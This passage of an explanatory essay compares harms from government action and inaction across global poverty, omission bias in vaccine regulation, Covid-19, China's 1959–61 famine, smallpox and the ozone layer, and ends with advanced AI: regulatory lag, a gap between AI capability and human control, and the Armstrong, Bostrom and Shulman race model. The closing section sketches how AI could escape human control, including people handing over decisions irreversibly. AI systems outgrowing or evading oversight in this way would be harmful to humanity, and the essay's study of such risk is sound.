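| Comparison | People in extreme poverty | Verdict on a world with 800 million extremely poor people |
|---|---|---|
| The past | 1,200 million | The order has helped 400 million |
| A world in which the order never arose | Unknown | Unknown |
| A just and feasible order | 300 million | The order harms 500 million |

Pogge attacks the first comparison with an analogy to American slavery. Even if the proportion of Americans in slavery had been falling by 1845 and their treatment had been improving, he argues, enslaved people's claim to freedom would have been just as strong. Risse had tried to deal with a similar case, racial segregation, by pointing out that an identifiable group kept another in an inferior position within a single society. Pogge answers that the world now also has shared institutions and an identifiable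 elite that shapes them.

The slavery analogy shows that progress doesn't excuse a continuing wrong. But everyone now agrees that slavery is a wrong that some people inflict on others, while Pogge and Risse disagree about whether the rules of trade and lending are one. Pogge's baseline resembles the best feasible policy in the health agency example. Falling short of that is an inaction failure unless the rules themselves made people poorer, so his case depends on what particular rules do. Risse's baseline is the past, which differs from the present in many ways, and vaccines and better crops might have reduced poverty under other rules too.

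Comparing the world with and without one rule at a time would be more useful. Risse himself notes that researchers can compare countries inside the World Trade Organization with similar ones outside it. He doubts that the rules on borrowing and resources matter much, because people seized power for its own sake long before any global order rewarded them for it. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil wealth has helped authoritarian governments survive since the 1970s. This partly supports Pogge, but it doesn't show what would happen if foreigners stopped buying the oil.

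According to Finnin's *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, Risse concedes that the global order harms the poor insofar as it neglects ways of helping them build better institutions. Foot would have called that allowing harm. Steinhoff (2012) argues in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* that even if Pogge is right about governments, it doesn't follow that each of their citizens is harming anybody.

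### Omission bias

A change of baseline can alter people's choices even when the outcomes are the same. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described it to another group as certain to let 400 die, only 22 per cent preferred it.

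Psychologists have also found that many people prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act, a tendency called omission bias. Ritov and Baron asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely but might have fatal side effects. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would vaccinate their own child, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Anyone who cared only about the number of deaths should have accepted a rate as high as 9 in 10,000.

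| Version of the story | Highest acceptable rate, own child | Highest acceptable rate, law |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine has fatal side effects | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only certain children are susceptible to the side effects, and no test is available | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

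The first and last rows both concern deaths of vaccinated children, yet participants tolerated more deaths when the vaccine had failed to stop the flu than when the vaccine itself had caused them. The middle rows show that people become more reluctant when they know that a relevant fact is missing, even if they cannot find it out and the overall risk is unchanged. Choosing for the public made no significant difference.

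The sample was small and the choices were imaginary. Ritov and Baron also wrote that most participants in their studies showed no bias, though they thought the large minority who did could still affect public policy. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. About half of the 200 people contacted replied. Those who had rejected the vaccine for their children were more likely to show omission bias, but they were also more likely to think the vaccine was more dangerous than going without it, which would be reason enough to refuse.

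Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), argued that such studies had not demonstrated omission bias. Baron and Ritov responded in 2004 with new experiments in which the bias still appeared. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues combined 21 samples and found a moderate average effect, with some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or assigned blame than when they made decisions themselves.

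### Why regulators delay

That last finding suggests how the bias could influence regulators who don't share it. If the public blames an agency more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, a sensible official will lean towards delay. Victims of a bad approval can usually name the drug that hurt them, but patients who die waiting for a treatment may never have heard of it. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency's approvals, but that he knew of none about a failure to approve a drug.

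The law can create the same incentive for manufacturers. Ritov and Baron note that American courts held companies liable for the vaccines they made but not for deciding not to make one. In 1987 the only American manufacturer of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus was setting aside 70 per cent of the vaccine's price for lawsuits. The vaccine was thought to cause a permanent injury in one in 310,000 doses, far less damage than whooping cough alone had once done.

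A rotavirus vaccine shows how much harm this sort of caution can do. In 1999 its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market because it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. That was defensible in the United States, where rotavirus killed few children. Elsewhere the virus was killing several hundred thousand children a year, or about one in every 300 born worldwide. At those rates, among 30,000 children, the virus would kill about 100 and the vaccine would cause about three blockages. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half the deaths, it would have saved far more children than it killed. But health officials in poorer countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had abandoned, and most of those countries waited many years for a replacement.

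Regulators do not always lean towards delay. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility were biased towards action instead. Patients can also draw attention to the harm caused by waiting. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs, and within weeks the agency announced quicker procedures for life-threatening diseases.

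Some delays are justified because waiting produces information. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a month, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a new vaccine has a hidden defect that would kill 5,000. A three-month trial would certainly reveal it. Waiting costs 300 lives and saves an expected 500, so the agency should wait. If the trial took six months, waiting would cost 600 lives and the agency should approve the vaccine at once. In general, delay is worthwhile if

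p × L > d × t

where p is the probability of a defect, L is the number of deaths it would cause, d is the number of deaths per month of delay, and t is the length of the delay in months. L is smaller if the agency can spot the defect early and withdraw the product. It is larger if a scandal would make people refuse other vaccines.

Caution is also more reasonable if the people at risk are not the ones who would benefit. Ritov and Baron cite an old argument that hurricanes should not be seeded to weaken them because the remaining damage might fall on different people. They regard this as omission bias, because seeding would reduce the total damage. Under Quinn's argument, the newly endangered towns have a better case, since they never agreed to be put at risk to protect their neighbours. The government could offer them compensation in advance, but only for damage that money can repair.

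## What past disasters and successes show

A vaccine regulator makes one decision at a time, so researchers can estimate fairly directly how many people died because of a delay. In a pandemic or a famine, many officials make decisions that affect one another, sometimes across dozens of countries, so estimates of what better government would have achieved vary widely and depend even more on the choice of baseline.

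### Covid-19 and the lost month

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) concluded that governments could have prevented the Covid-19 pandemic. The panel had reviewed the response to Covid-19 at the request of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member states. Scientists had warned of a pandemic for years, but governments had not paid for adequate preparations. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, which the panel considered much too late. Many governments then waited to see what would happen instead of trying to contain the virus. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*.

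A month's delay matters because infections multiply. If they double every four days, 1,000 infections become 128,000 in four weeks. A health service that could have traced the contacts of the first 1,000 people has little chance of doing the same for 128,000.

The panel wanted faster alarms. These would help, but many governments did little for weeks after the January alarm, and the WHO has no power to make them act. World Politics Review criticised the panel for offering no mechanism to enforce compliance.

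By May 2021 the official Covid death toll had passed 3.3 million (Medical Xpress, 2021). Many countries recorded only some of their Covid deaths, so researchers prefer to estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. The WHO later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the 5.4 million Covid deaths governments had reported.

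That estimate compares actual deaths with those expected in a world without the virus, which is the wrong baseline for judging governments because even the best policy would not have saved everyone. The panel instead pointed to the low death tolls in several countries that acted as soon as the WHO declared the emergency, according to Harvard Gazette's *experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021). New Zealand, for example, had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021.

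But New Zealand is a remote island country, and South Korea and Taiwan had learned from earlier outbreaks of related viruses. Their success also shows only that a government could protect its own people while the virus spread elsewhere. Stopping the virus everywhere depended on the weakest national effort. About 20 countries had confirmed cases by the end of January. If each had a 90 per cent chance of containing its outbreak, the chance that all 20 would succeed was 12 per cent. The panel's report therefore gives strong evidence that quicker action would have saved a great many lives, but much weaker evidence that it would have prevented the pandemic.

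The failure went beyond inaction. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19.

Governments also got some things right, notably paying for Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated only 2.5 million up to late 2024, partly because they assumed the virus would have killed fewer unvaccinated people. Both teams estimated that vaccines saved millions of lives, but their figures differ by a factor of eight because no one could observe how many people would have died without vaccines.

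### An unfinished pandemic agreement

The main collective response to these failures is a treaty called the Pandemic Agreement. According to the WHO, its member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that the treaty can't take effect without an annex on sharing pathogens, which negotiators have been unable to agree on since July 2025.

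The annex concerns an old dispute over what countries should get in return for sharing pathogens. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens quickly. Many of these pathogens appear in poor countries, which then struggle to obtain the vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason. Governments took four years to agree on a remedy for influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples through the WHO must give something back, such as a share of their vaccines. The new agreement would extend the idea to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it free.

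*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from the African countries and the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts with manufacturers. The plans differ on who should hold the pathogen samples and data, and on when a company begins to owe something in return. Under the African plan, samples and data stay with the country or region, and a company gets access only after signing a contract to share the benefits. Some negotiators object that companies may be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered in November 2026 that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it, and that countries will share quickly if they can see what they will get in return.

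The World Health Assembly had already extended the deadline by a year, to May 2027. A round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, and negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). That month the European Union's negotiator warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). After the November round, governments again committed to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

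In February 2020 many governments did too little about a danger they had just heard of. In the negotiations over sharing pathogen samples, governments know the danger and are working on it, but they disagree about who should benefit. African governments have good reason to hold out, because the samples are among the few things they have that rich countries need, and rich countries bought most of the early Covid vaccines. According to Ramakrishnan, a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

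Delaying the agreement still puts lives at risk. Suppose that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, and that the finished agreement would prevent 5 per cent of its 15 million deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to an expected 15,000 deaths that the agreement would have prevented. If another year of talks didn't improve the agreement, nothing would offset that loss. If it raised the preventable share from 5 to 6 per cent, the better agreement would save an expected 3,000 more lives a year and make up for the delay in five years.

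### Extreme poverty

Pamlin and Armstrong use extreme poverty as their example of a failure to act. According to the World Bank (2026), 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of humanity, lived in extreme poverty in 2024. The bank counts people who live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. It expects the number to fall to 811 million, or 9.8 per cent, in 2026.

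Older figures are hard to compare with these because the bank has changed the poverty line several times. The line was $2.15 until June 2025, when the change to $3.00, together with new data, raised the count from 713 million to 838 million. ONE Campaign's *Poverty’s meteoric rise* (2025) notes that this increase did not reflect a real change in people's lives.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to ending extreme poverty. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used household surveys from 23 countries to estimate the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1 per cent of the population through payments to households. Governments don't know exactly how poor each household is, so some of the money would go to people who don't need it, and the payments would cost 5.5 times as much as perfectly targeted ones. Even so, the worldwide cost would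 be about 0.3 per cent of global income, or $318 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. That is affordable, though it exceeds all official foreign aid, which was about $210 billion in 2024. Aid grants for reducing poverty fell by 8.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*.

The size of the failure depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Extremely poor people | The actual figure for 2026, 811 million, is |
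|---|---|---|
| The situation in 1990 | 2.3 billion | about 1.5 billion lower |
| Progress continues at the pace of 2000 to 2013 | 568 million | 243 million higher |
| Governments cut poverty to 1 per cent | about 83 million | about 730 million higher |

The fall in extreme poverty since 1990 is a great achievement. Most of it came from economic growth in East and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, so those countries deserve more of the credit than international institutions do. About 730 million people are still in extreme poverty, which is an enormous failure to act if the payments could reach them.

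More than half of the extremely poor live in nine economies, and by 2030 about 87 per cent will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or war-torn places, or in both, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026). Mahler, an economist at the World Bank, says governments must tackle conflict and poor governance, among other problems, to stop poverty from rising again. A government at war may block aid, and it may have caused the poverty that made aid necessary. Much of what looks like the world's failure to help is therefore also the result of another government's harmful rule.

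### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

China accounts for a large part of the fall in global poverty since 1990. Three decades earlier, its government had presided over the deadliest famine in history. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million, counting deaths above the normal rate in the surrounding years.

In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years. It had already taken control of farming and banned private trade in grain. Peasants could not leave their villages or store their own grain. Communal kitchens fed them from what remained after the state had taken its share to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. In 1959 grain production per person fell by about 15 per cent, but the state increased the amount it took. Production fell partly because of the weather and partly because the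 campaign had drawn workers away from the fields.

The usual explanation for the famine is a poor harvest and heavy procurement. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argued in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that these two alone could not have produced a famine, because the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat.

They estimated that people, including children and the old, needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. After procurement, the 1959 harvest left the rural population with an average of about 2,329. The survival figure looks low for people who have to farm for months, but the argument doesn't depend on it because the countryside kept more than the higher amount too. To push the average below 804, the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, three to four times the reported share.

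Food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Death rates did vary much more between provinces during the famine than in other years. Meng and colleagues also compared counties within provinces, using the 1990 census to count survivors from each birth year. These counts, too, varied more for people born in the famine years.

During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, although the two had no clear connection in normal years. Because officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, the researchers also estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population, and found the same pattern. Political fanaticism in the productive provinces doesn't explain it, since officials there, if anything, pursued the Great Leap Forward less zealously.

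Meng and colleagues explained the pattern by the way the state set its quotas. Planners predicted each region's harvest from earlier ones, decided how much the region needed, and claimed the rest in advance. They did not lower the quota when the harvest fell short. Let T be the expected harvest per person, Q the actual harvest and S the amount that the planners meant to leave. The state takes T − S, so the region keeps

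Q − (T − S) = S − (T − Q)

A region's food supply thus falls by the full shortfall, T − Q. Productive regions usually had larger shortfalls because they had more output to lose. The following invented figures, in kilograms per person, show the effect in two provinces with equal populations and planned needs of 200.

| | Fertile province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 220 |
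| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 20 per cent lower | 240 | 176 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 156 |

If people need 145 kilograms to survive, only the fertile province starves, although an equal share of 148 kilograms would have kept everyone alive. The state could have prevented every death and still collected as much grain by taking 94 kilograms per person from the fertile province and 26 from the poor one.

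The researchers roughly estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths, leaving more than half to other causes. It could have operated even if every official had reported honestly, because the government often needed more than a year to establish the size of a harvest. This strongly supports Hayek's and Scott's worries about distant planners. Fear made the delay worse. A purge in 1957 had removed many capable officials, including statisticians. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, other leaders did not believe him, and Mao dismissed him.

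The famine also involved a failure to act. The government held large grain reserves but did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after many of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. Still, the famine was mainly a case of harmful governance, because the state had taken the peasants' food and forbidden them to store food, trade it or travel to find it.

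### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. His main example was India. Famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, but India has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the authorities employed millions of people on public works so that they could afford food.

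Critics point to famines under elected governments in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Sudan in 1988, when hunger killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south during a civil war. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has also pointed to deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though far fewer people died in them.

Sen's defenders can answer that some of these democracies were not functioning. That is reasonable for southern Sudan, where many of the victims had no real vote. But if every famine counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could count against Sen's claim. It is more convincing to claim only that elections and a free press make famine less likely among people whose votes matter. Even this is hard to test, because most democracies are fairly rich, and rich countries seldom have famines under any government. China has also avoided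 famine since 1961 without becoming a democracy, after greatly reducing the share of the harvest that the state took.

Sen's comparison of India and China also supports those who fear inaction. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze noted that India's death rate in 1986 was 12 per 1,000 people and China's was 7. In a population of 781 million, that difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Over eight years it came to about 31 million, more than China's famine had killed by their estimate. India's newspapers and voters had prevented famine but tolerated ordinary hunger and disease. The calculation measures India against China's success in basic health care, so the party that had governed disastrously during the famine had also, by that measure, governed unusually well.

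### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. In 1959 the WHO's members voted to eradicate the disease but provided little money. When a more serious campaign began in 1967, smallpox was still killing up to two million people a year. Health workers stopped relying on mass vaccination and instead searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, which stopped the virus from spreading. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid around two-thirds of it.

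Without the eradication campaign, other countries would probably still have made progress against smallpox, which Europe and North America had already eliminated through national vaccination programmes. If deaths had halved every ten years from two million a year, smallpox would have killed about 28 million people in the 49 years since 1977, compared with almost 100 million if deaths had stayed constant. Even using the lower figure, the campaign cost only about $11 per life saved.

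Good management helped eradicate smallpox, but so did the nature of the disease. Smallpox infected only humans and caused an obvious rash, and a single dose of a cheap, heat-stable vaccine gave protection for years. The WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 with a much larger budget, but abandoned it in 1969. Mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticides, and no vaccine existed.

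The campaign also did some harm that an estimate of lives saved does not include. The historian Paul Greenough documented cases in 1970s South Asia in which vaccination teams used physical force on people who refused.

### The ozone layer

Refrigerators and spray cans once commonly contained chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments phased out almost all production and provided money for poorer countries to switch,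 and every country eventually joined.

Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) kept growing by 3 per cent a year (*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, 2009). In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. In reality the ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that their continued growth would have added about 2.5°C to global warming by the end of the century, partly because stronger ultraviolet light would have damaged plants that absorb carbon.

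These models overstate the protocol's effect, because governments would probably have acted before two-thirds of the ozone was gone. A later treaty is a more realistic baseline. Ten more years of growth at 3 per cent would have raised annual production by about a third before the cuts began, and the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. The delay would have been harmful, but far less so than losing the ozone layer.

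The United States had unusually good incentives to join the Montreal Protocol. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein quoted an official estimate from the 1980s that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefit would still have been $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost, so it did not face a prisoners' dilemma. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Sunstein quoted American costs of $325 billion and benefits of $12 billion. Both sets of figures depend on debatable assumptions, but the contrast is too large for the assumptions to explain fully.

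DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to profit from the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave reluctant countries a reason to join. The remedy caused a new problem, since many of the substitutes were strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down.

### What the successes had in common

| Condition | Smallpox | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | New pandemics |
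|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap remedy | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Increasingly for electricity, less so for steel and aviation | Only in part, since a vaccine comes after the outbreak |
| Few producers or decision-makers | No, about 30 countries still had the disease in 1967 | Yes | No | No |
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes, from 1985 | Yes, but much of it comes later | Only once people fall ill |
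| Penalty for staying out | Slight | Trade restrictions | Few so far | None |

The condition that both successes most clearly shared was a cheap remedy. The smallpox campaign succeeded without a small group of producers or serious trade penalties, so neither is essential. Having only a few actors involved isn't sufficient either, because a few states hold nearly all nuclear warheads and rivalry still keeps them armed. Both campaigns also had clear goals (no cases of smallpox and almost no CFCs), so governments didn't face the uncertain threshold that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

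Governments can create some of these conditions. The ozone treaty encouraged the development of CFC substitutes by guaranteeing that they would have buyers. Subsidies did something similar for solar panels, whose price fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s. In 2026 the European Union began imposing a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which gives exporting countries a weaker version of the ozone treaty's incentive.

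Countries sometimes have an incentive to hide pandemic threats. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa. Another country might decide not to report a new variant. An agreement that rewarded countries for sharing would help, which is a good argument for the annex that negotiators have yet to finish.

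### Limits of the evidence

These cases are few, and people study them because their results were striking. Quinlan (2020), in *Five challenges to humanity*, compared 18 disasters, from workplace accidents to Covid-19, and found that clear warnings had preceded all but one. He denied that this was hindsight and argued that a prudent authority would have acted on the warnings. But Quinlan chose the cases, and all of them were disasters. If experts had given equally clear warnings of 500 other disasters that never happened, only 17 of 517 warnings, or about 3 per cent, would have come true. Officials who ignored a warning would then look much less foolish, although acting on every warning could still be wise where precautions are cheap.

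Successful prevention leaves little to study. Nobody can list all the epidemics that routine health inspections prevented, so a history of visible disasters makes governments look worse than they are. It also leaves out the disasters that were avoided only by luck, and that omission makes governments look better.

These cases don't show whether failing to act or making things worse is the greater danger, because most involve both. During China's famine, the government took the peasants' grain and then failed to return it in time. Officials in Wuhan suppressed a warning about Covid-19, and other governments made little use of the warnings they received. Ranking the cases by death toll would also be misleading, because the share of deaths that governments could have prevented differs. Covid-19's 14.9 million excess deaths include many that no government could have prevented, whereas China's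 rulers could have prevented most of the famine deaths by taking less grain.

None of these disasters came close to an existential catastrophe. Covid-19 killed about 0.2 per cent of humanity in its first two years, and China's famine killed between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of humanity. Both are far below the 10 per cent that the Global Priorities Project used as a threshold for global catastrophe. People could also learn from them. China's government cut its grain quotas, and the smallpox campaign drew on the failure of the campaign against malaria. Nobody could make such corrections after human extinction or under a permanent world tyranny, so the record of governments improving after a first failure offers limited reassurance.

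## Advanced AI when governments do too little

China's government could cut its grain quotas after the famine because the country had survived. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may give governments less chance to learn from their mistakes, because the technology can change a great deal while a legislature debates a single law, and some mistakes could be permanent.

### Why delay is expensive

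The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators added some, and these began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. In 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks the best models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 170-fold in 52 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because a law about how developers must behave goes out of date more slowly than a law about a particular product.

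In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He pointed out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now wrote most of the big AI companies' software.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them:

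G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second. Neither term has an agreed unit, so the formula can guide thinking but can't measure the gap. A widening gap doesn't prove that catastrophe is coming, because safeguards may still have a margin to spare, and a gap that has stopped growing may already be too wide. An accident can end in extinction only if the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to recover.

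Inaction is dangerous partly because it can weaken several of these defences at once. Suppose three independent defences each fail one time in ten, so that all three fail together one time in a thousand. If years of neglect raise each failure rate to one in two, all three fail together one time in eight.

Governments that act late may also be unable to undo the harm. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower process, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't realistically take them back, perhaps while living in comfort. By contrast, if governments had waited another ten years to protect the ozone layer, many people would have died as a result, but governments could still have stopped CFC production.

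The people who could act sooner have reasons not to. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes a survey of experts, points out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while everybody shares the benefit. One expert noted that a developer might earn trillions of dollars from an AI that could automate the whole economy, but would never have to pay for causing human extinction.

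### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would choose. In the model, n teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

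A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is 2, the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

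Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

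ε × se/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The teams gain nothing from the added danger because they all reduce safety equally, so each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, as it would if they had all chosen complete safety. A team's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the dangerous race and 0.2 in the safe one.

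The race doesn't stay safe without an enforceable agreement. If every other team has chosen complete safety, a team that lowers its own safety by 0.01 gains 0.005 from the extra chance of winning and loses only 0.002 from the extra danger. This is the same kind of collective action problem that stops states from cutting emissions.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses

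s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

or complete safety if x is large enough. Weak teams take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team knows every other's capability, the strongest always wins, and it needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. The runner-up could overtake by lowering its safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay if Δ is at least se, so the leader can afford a safety level of

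s = Δ/e

and no more. A leader with a small advantage and a hated rival will therefore be reckless.

The table applies their formulas to races in which μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |
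| 2 | 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

These races become more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. More surprisingly, they also become more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is behind has a reason to take bigger risks, and the leader has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close.

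However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats several others. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities can also be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

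Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. Their result about information poses a problem for regulators, because an agreement to slow down needs inspectors, whose findings could speed up the race if they reached competitors. The researchers also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. A sensible compromise might be for inspectors to report their findings to a government but not to the other companies.

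### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, enmity is low and the danger can vanish. With five ignorant teams and μ = 2, every team chooses complete safety once enmity (e) falls to 0.4. So the model shows that races end badly under some conditions, which may or may not hold. It also gives every pair of teams the same enmity and lets them settle their safety levels at once, whereas real companies adjust over years. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications.

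The model is too optimistic in assuming that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. If nobody knows how to do that, some danger remains even without a race.

The public doesn't appear in the model, but we can bring it in through e, or enmity, which compares what a team loses when a rival succeeds with what it loses in a disaster. A company that cared only about its own business might lose as much from a rival's success as from a disaster that mainly harmed other people, so its e would be close to 1. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would make a disaster worse for them than a rival's success, which would lower e. This argument for liability fails for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to sue.

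The model also has no government. A government that could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 on all five teams would cut the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 10 per cent without changing any team's chance of winning. The minimum would have to apply to all five, because a rule that bound only four would give the fifth an advantage.

### What 272 experts expected

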